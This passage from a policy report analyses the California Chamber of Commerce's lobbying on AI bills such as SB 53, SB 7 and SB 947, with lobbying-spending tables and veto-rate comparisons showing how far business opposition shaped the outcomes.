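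The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million was a mixed result for business. The July amendments had reserved the $10 million penalty for a developer that knowingly put lives at risk more than once. An unknowing and harmless violation, such as publishing a report late, carried a penalty of at most $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix it. The September text replaced these tiers with a single maximum of $1 million, with penalties scaled to the severity of the violation, and dropped the 30-day correction period. This lowered the maximum for the worst conduct but raised it for paperwork errors, and the coalition complained about the increase. The penalties were still well below those in New York's RAISE Act, which at that stage went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

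The coalition won part of what it wanted on confidentiality. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. By September, the bill only required them to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential. The coalition still objected to the default three-month reporting schedule and warned that hackers or foreign governments might obtain the summaries.

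SB 53 also overrides local rules on frontier models. Preemption is one of the chamber's general conditions for AI laws, but it is not among the requests the committee quoted, so this change is harder to attribute to the coalition.

Documents link the removal of the independent audits more closely to the Business Software Alliance than to the coalition. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that on July 16 the Assembly committee added yearly audits, to start in 2030, despite objections from technology companies. The coalition had written its letter before that amendment. On August 21 the Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that AI auditors had no agreed standards and that audits could expose trade secrets. The audit requirement had been removed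 from the bill by September.

The alliance had also objected that an employee's accidental access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, would count as a safety incident. Under the September text, unauthorized access counts only if it results in death or injury. The chamber probably welcomed both changes, since it had opposed AB 1405, the bill on AI auditors, as premature.

The governor's experts supplied most of the law's design, and the coalition cited them when they agreed with its position. The experts had warned against defining coverage by a developer's size, because small companies can build powerful models. The Assembly committee still added a revenue threshold of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had used in its own proposal, and later amendments raised it to $500 million. The coalition complained that the threshold left out dangerous models from small developers.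 Taken literally, it was asking for more duties on small companies, although it often objects to AI bills on their behalf. It also overstated the gap, since smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents and publish basic information.

The coalition argued that whistleblowers needed no new protection because existing law already protects employees who report illegal acts. The experts had pointed out that a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. They suggested wider protection, and the Legislature followed their advice.

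The coalition's September letter addressed the September 5 text, so its opposition was still current when SB 53 reached its final votes. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on September 29. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) praised the bill's "commonsense guardrails" and support for innovation.

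### Chatbots and liability

The final versions of the other two 2025 laws had already met some of the chamber's year-end objections. CalChamber (2025) objected that SB 243 would burden companion chatbot companies, including those with general-purpose models, with notices, annual reports and outside audits, and would let individuals sue. The enacted law does not require audits, but companies must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if users might otherwise take it for a person, and must report yearly on their handling of suicidal users. Injured users can also sue.

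AB 316 counts as a loss in the scorecard, but its final text came much closer to what the chamber wanted. The chamber feared that courts might read the bill as barring any evidence about an AI system, even evidence on causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The enacted law stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it expressly preserves evidence on all three points. The chamber still listed its position as "oppose unless amended", so either it wanted more or its report describes an earlier version.

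### The pricing algorithm law

AB 325, by Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, brings pricing algorithms used by several businesses under the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust law. It became law even though SB 295, another bill against algorithmic price coordination, had failed.

Newsom also signed SB 763, which the chamber opposed. It raises the maximum Cartwright Act penalty from $1 million to $6 million for companies and from $250,000 to $1 million for individuals. The new rules on pricing software are under the same act.

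## The chamber's influence compared with technology companies and labor

In 2024 the chamber reported spending almost $5.4 million on lobbying the state, less than half of Google's total and about $2 million more than the largest union spender, the state council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). These figures come from a CalMatters analysis of filings with the secretary of state, reprinted by San Jose Inside as *Lobbyists Spent More Than $500M in Sacramento Last Year*.

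| Organization | Lobbying reported for 2024 | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Western States Petroleum Association | $17.4 million | 1 |
| Google | $11.9 million | 4 |
| Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | $7.4 million | 5 |
| CalChamber | $5.4 million | 6 |
| California Business Roundtable | $5.0 million | 7 |
| SEIU state council | $3.4 million | 10 |
| California Teachers Association | $3.1 million | Outside the top ten |

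The chamber's lead over SEIU may not be typical. In spring 2024, KQED reported that the union had spent $80 million on lobbying since 2005, more than the chamber and second only to the petroleum association.

### What the spending figures leave out

Google's and CCIA's totals overlap because Google paid the association $7 million to lobby on its behalf, and both had to report the money. Together they reported $19.3 million but spent about $12.3 million. CalMatters could not remove such overlaps from its statewide total of roughly $540 million because the filings don't distinguish payments to other lobbying organizations from payments to political or media consultants.

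The filings also don't show how much was spent on each bill. California does not require lobbyists to disclose which offices they met with or which bills each one worked on. Google's spending jumped in the third quarter of 2024, when it was fighting both AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism, and outsiders can't tell how much it spent on each.

The problem is worse for the chamber because it lobbies on so many subjects. Digital Democracy's *California Chamber of Commerce* lists 994 appearances by chamber lobbyists at legislative hearings from 2015 to 2018 and since 2023. The chamber's estimates suggest AI is a small part of this work. CalChamber's *Advocacy in Action 2025* (2025) values the defeat of AB 1018, the automated decisions bill, at $2.5 billion in avoided costs and the veto of SB 7 at $2.4 billion. Together they are about 2 percent of the $250 billion the chamber claimed for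 the year. Two bills on past greenhouse gas emissions account for $150 billion of that total.

AI and cryptocurrency companies spent $39 million on state politics in 2025. That figure includes campaign contributions and donations to nonprofits at officials' request, so it is not comparable with the chamber's lobbying total. According to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*, Meta spent nearly $30 million of it, including $20 million for a new committee to support candidates who favor less AI regulation. Meta spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying, Google more than $3.5 million, Anthropic more than $200,000 and OpenAI more than $155,000, for a total of about $8.5 million. A full comparison would also have to include campaign spending by the chamber's political action committees.

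Totals for lobbying firms are even less useful here. Capitol Weekly put payments to these firms at more than $351 million in 2025, but that figure leaves out the wages of in-house lobbyists, and the chamber's main advocates on AI and employment bills are on its own staff.

### Success rates

CalMatters compared organizations' public positions on bills in the 2023–2024 session with the bills' outcomes. Corporate lobbying succeeded about 60 percent of the time. SEIU and the California Teachers Association, which took positions on hundreds of bills, each got the outcome it wanted nearly 70 percent of the time.

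These rates are a poor guide to AI bills, because CalMatters counted opposition as successful only if the bill failed in the Legislature. It counted a veto as a loss for the bill's opponents and a win for its supporters. SB 1047, the frontier model bill, would therefore count as a loss for the chamber, even though the chamber asked the governor to veto it and he did. The method also ignores amendments, so an opponent that gets half of a bill removed before it passes still counts as having lost.

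The chamber's success rate depends heavily on whether vetoes count as successes. In the core count of AI bills, the chamber opposed or demanded changes to 11 in the 2023–2024 session. Five stalled, a success rate of 45 percent by CalMatters' rule. Newsom vetoed two more, and counting those raises the rate to 64 percent. In 2025 the chamber again opposed or demanded changes to 11 bills. Five stalled and Newsom vetoed three, so the rate was 45 percent without the vetoes and 73 percent with them. These figures exclude the two bills on which the chamber went neutral and the two it offered to support if amended.

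### How often bills fail anyway

Most proposals do not become law in the year the Legislature considers them. The chamber tracks close to 3,000 a year, according to CalChamber's *2025 Major Victories* (2026). Micheli (2025) reported in *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* that only 917 bills reached the governor in 2025. If the chamber's figure is close to the number of proposals before the Legislature that year, about seven in ten did not reach the governor, though some could still pass in 2026.

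AI bills fail about as often. Botero's *California 2025 legislative wrap-up* counts at least 33 privacy and AI bills in 2025. The Legislature passed 16, and Newsom signed 11 and vetoed five, so two-thirds did not become law. At that rate, about seven of the 11 AI bills that the chamber opposed or wanted changed in 2025 would have failed, and eight did. The comparison is imperfect because Botero's list includes privacy bills and some of the same AI bills, but it gives little reason to think that the chamber's opposition made an AI bill much more likely to fail.

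Five of the 11 opposed bills stalled in the Legislature, a slightly lower rate than for Botero's 33 bills, of which 17 stalled. The opposed bills fared unusually badly only once they reached the governor.

| Bills that reached the governor | Vetoed | Signed | Veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bills, 2024 | 189 | 1,017 | 16% |
| All bills the chamber opposed, 2024 | 21 | 30 | 41% |
| All bills, 2025 | 123 | 794 | 13% |
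| Privacy and AI bills, 2025 | 5 | 11 | 31% |
| Core AI bills the chamber opposed or wanted changed, 2024 and 2025 | 5 | 7 | 42% |

Newsom was more than twice as likely to veto a bill if the chamber opposed it. But the chamber opposes bills that impose costs and new duties, and other trade associations, local governments and state agencies often dislike the same bills. Newsom would have vetoed some of them without a letter from the chamber. The totals for all bills come from Micheli, a lobbyist and law professor who also signed the chamber's veto request on SB 7 for the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce. However, anyone can check his counts against the public record.

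The chamber's record looks stronger on the bills it labels job killers. Barrera told members that only one of the 18 bills on the 2024 list reached the governor, who signed it. But the list had none of the core AI bills, and it included new taxes and a government-run health plan, which would have been hard to pass anyway.

### SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act"

The chamber and organized labor took opposite sides on SB 7. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. The Teamsters, SEIU, the nurses' association, the Communications Workers of America and many other unions supported it, as did the California Democratic Party.

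The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025) describes the version of the bill that reached the governor. Employers would have had to give workers written notice at least 30 days before first using an automated decision system that affected them. An employer could not have relied solely on such a system to discipline or fire someone, or to deactivate a gig worker's account. An employer that relied mainly on the system would have needed a human reviewer to check the output and look at other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. Employers could not have used customer ratings as the only or main input for decisions about a worker. Workers could have asked for a copy of the data behind a disciplinary decision, and violations would have carried a $500 penalty.

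About 70 organizations opposed the bill. Many were local chambers of commerce, and others represented hospitals, grocers, builders, winegrape growers, car washes and county governments. Technology companies had a much smaller presence, through TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association. Uber was the only large technology company to oppose the bill in its own name, and it had a direct interest because it manages drivers through an app.

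The Assembly weakened the bill considerably before passing it. It removed workers' rights to appeal a decision, correct their data and sue, dropped a ban on using the systems to predict workers' behavior, and exempted the vendors that supply the software. The chamber's coalition had objected to the rights to correct data and to sue, so it got part of what it wanted. The vendor exemption mattered most to software companies, and after that the dispute was largely between employers and unions. The coalition's other main complaints, about broad definitions and the inclusion of independent contractors, still applied to the final text.

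On September 11, 2025, the Assembly passed SB 7 by 45 votes to 17, four more than the bill needed. Eighteen members did not vote. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day, 28 to 9.

A week later, the chamber and more than 50 allies asked Newsom for a veto. CalChamber's *SB 7 (McNerney) Employment* (2025) argued that the notices would cover even simple scheduling software and that workers would receive too many for them to be useful. It added that a small business might not know who had built its software or what drove the results. The coalition also pointed out that the bill mistakenly required the notice to describe a data-correction right that the Assembly had already removed.

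Newsom agreed with the coalition's main argument, writing that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also defended customer ratings as a way to reward good employees. He did not address the complaints about contractors or confidential business information. His last reason, which was not in the coalition's letter, was that new state privacy rules would partly cover the problem and he wanted to see how well they worked before signing another law.

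### The agency rules behind the veto

Two state agencies had been writing rules on automated decisions while the Legislature debated its bills. The Civil Rights Department's rules, which took effect on October 1, 2025, prohibit employers from using automated systems to discriminate against applicants or employees. The California Privacy Protection Agency finalized its rules in July 2025, but businesses need not comply with the part on automated decisions until January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The privacy rules give employees notice, access to information and a way to opt out, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. By relying on the privacy rules, Newsom left workers without those protections for more than a year.

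The chamber had tried to stop the rules that Newsom cited. In February 2025, 18 legislators sent the privacy agency a letter on the Legislature's letterhead that criticized the agency's work and asked it to start again. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency’s AI Rule* (2025) reported that Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, the lead signer, confirmed the chamber had drafted the letter. The chamber declined to say whether it had played a role. Irwin was among the members who did not vote on SB 7, though the vote record doesn't show why.

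### Workplace monitoring bills

AB 1221, AB 1331 and SB 238, all on workplace surveillance tools, stalled in 2025. AB 1221 would have regulated the data that employers collect with these tools. AB 1331 would have barred monitoring in private, off-duty areas and required employers to disable the tools when workers were off duty.

The chamber claims credit for stopping the first two, but its *2025 Major Victories* does not mention SB 238. It argued that AB 1331 would have effectively banned security cameras, cybersecurity systems and anti-theft devices. The Senate analysts' summary describes a much narrower bill, although the chamber may have been referring to an earlier version.

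In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 947, a successor to SB 7. It requires human corroboration when an employer relies mainly on AI to discipline or fire someone. He also signed a version of AB 1331 limited to workplace bathrooms. The defeats in 2025 had therefore delayed some of the unions' demands by about a year. Micheli told CalMatters that a hard bill may take six or seven years, and until then "you could say you failed every year".

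### Who stood with the chamber

On SB 1047 and the automated decisions bills, the chamber and most large technology companies were on the same side, so the chamber's separate influence is hard to isolate. KQED reported that AB 2930, the 2024 automated decisions bill, drew opposition from nearly 100 companies in many industries, including Blue Shield of California, Pfizer and the dating company Bumble. SB 1047 had a narrower range of corporate opponents and passed both houses, while AB 2930 never got a final Senate vote. AB 1018 stopped at the same stage a year later. This pattern is consistent with legislators taking more notice when ordinary employers object, and the chamber is well placed to organize those employers. But SB 7 passed despite equally broad opposition, perhaps because the labor federation had made it a priority.

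Technology companies were divided on SB 53, the frontier model law, which Anthropic supported and the chamber's coalition amended but did not stop. There were earlier signs of a split. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Politico* that software industry lobbyists were helping to shape California's main AI bill. This was probably AB 331, the first of the automated decisions bills, and the chamber was leading other trade associations in opposing it. If so, the chamber took a harder line than part of the software industry rather than simply following its lead.

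The chamber had mixed results against unions. AB 2602, on digital replicas of performers, became law with the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The bill affected few employers outside entertainment, so the chamber had a smaller coalition to call on. SB 7 would have affected nearly every employer in the state. The legislature passed it over the opposition of the chamber's side, but the governor vetoed it.

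The chamber's opposition can't explain Newsom's decisions on chatbots, because it opposed both SB 243, which he signed, and AB 1064, which he vetoed.

### Who deserves the credit

Supporters of regulation tend to describe the chamber as mainly adding employers of every kind to campaigns that serve technology companies. Catherine Bracy, the founder of TechEquity, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, told CalMatters that technology companies' money has a "chilling effect" on legislators, who see Meta's campaign fund and worry that it could be spent against them. The $20 million Meta put into that fund is almost four times what the chamber spent on lobbying in 2024. But the chamber can get a grocers' association and the chamber of commerce in a legislator's own district to sign a letter more easily than Meta can. In the fight over the privacy agency's rules, a coalition representing companies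 such as Meta lobbied legislators alongside the chamber.

Most of the evidence that the chamber has power of its own comes from employment policy. It led the opposition to SB 7 with little visible help from the largest AI companies. It also got 18 legislators to sign a letter it had written, which takes trust as well as money. In 2024 it negotiated with unions and legislative leaders over changes to the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers sue over labor violations on the state's behalf. The agreement, which did not concern AI, shows that the chamber can bargain directly with labor.

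The chamber's claims about its influence vary with the audience. After the SB 7 veto, CalChamber publicly thanked Newsom for listening to "a broad, diverse coalition". Barrera, too, gave much of the credit for the 2024 results to other business groups and local chambers. But after one round of suspense file decisions, according to CalChamber, its chief of staff for policy, Ben Golombek, said that "CalChamber's efforts" had led to several bills being abandoned or amended. In *2025 Major Victories* the chamber wrote that all 29 bills it had labeled cost drivers had failed or lost their objectionable provisions. That generous definition can count AB 325, the pricing algorithm bill, as a success, even though the chamber still opposed the bill when Newsom signed it.

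Unions credit their successes to organizing and usually name an opponent other than the chamber. When Newsom signed SB 947, Liz Shuler, president of the national AFL-CIO, celebrated a victory over "Big Tech" and "a massive corporate lobbying campaign" (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026). The chamber had opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

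Electoral politics may explain more of that result than either side's account does. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reported that labor leaders had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. Newsom signed seven of the nine. The chamber had opposed both SB 7 and SB 947, so its opposition alone can't explain why he vetoed the first and signed the second.
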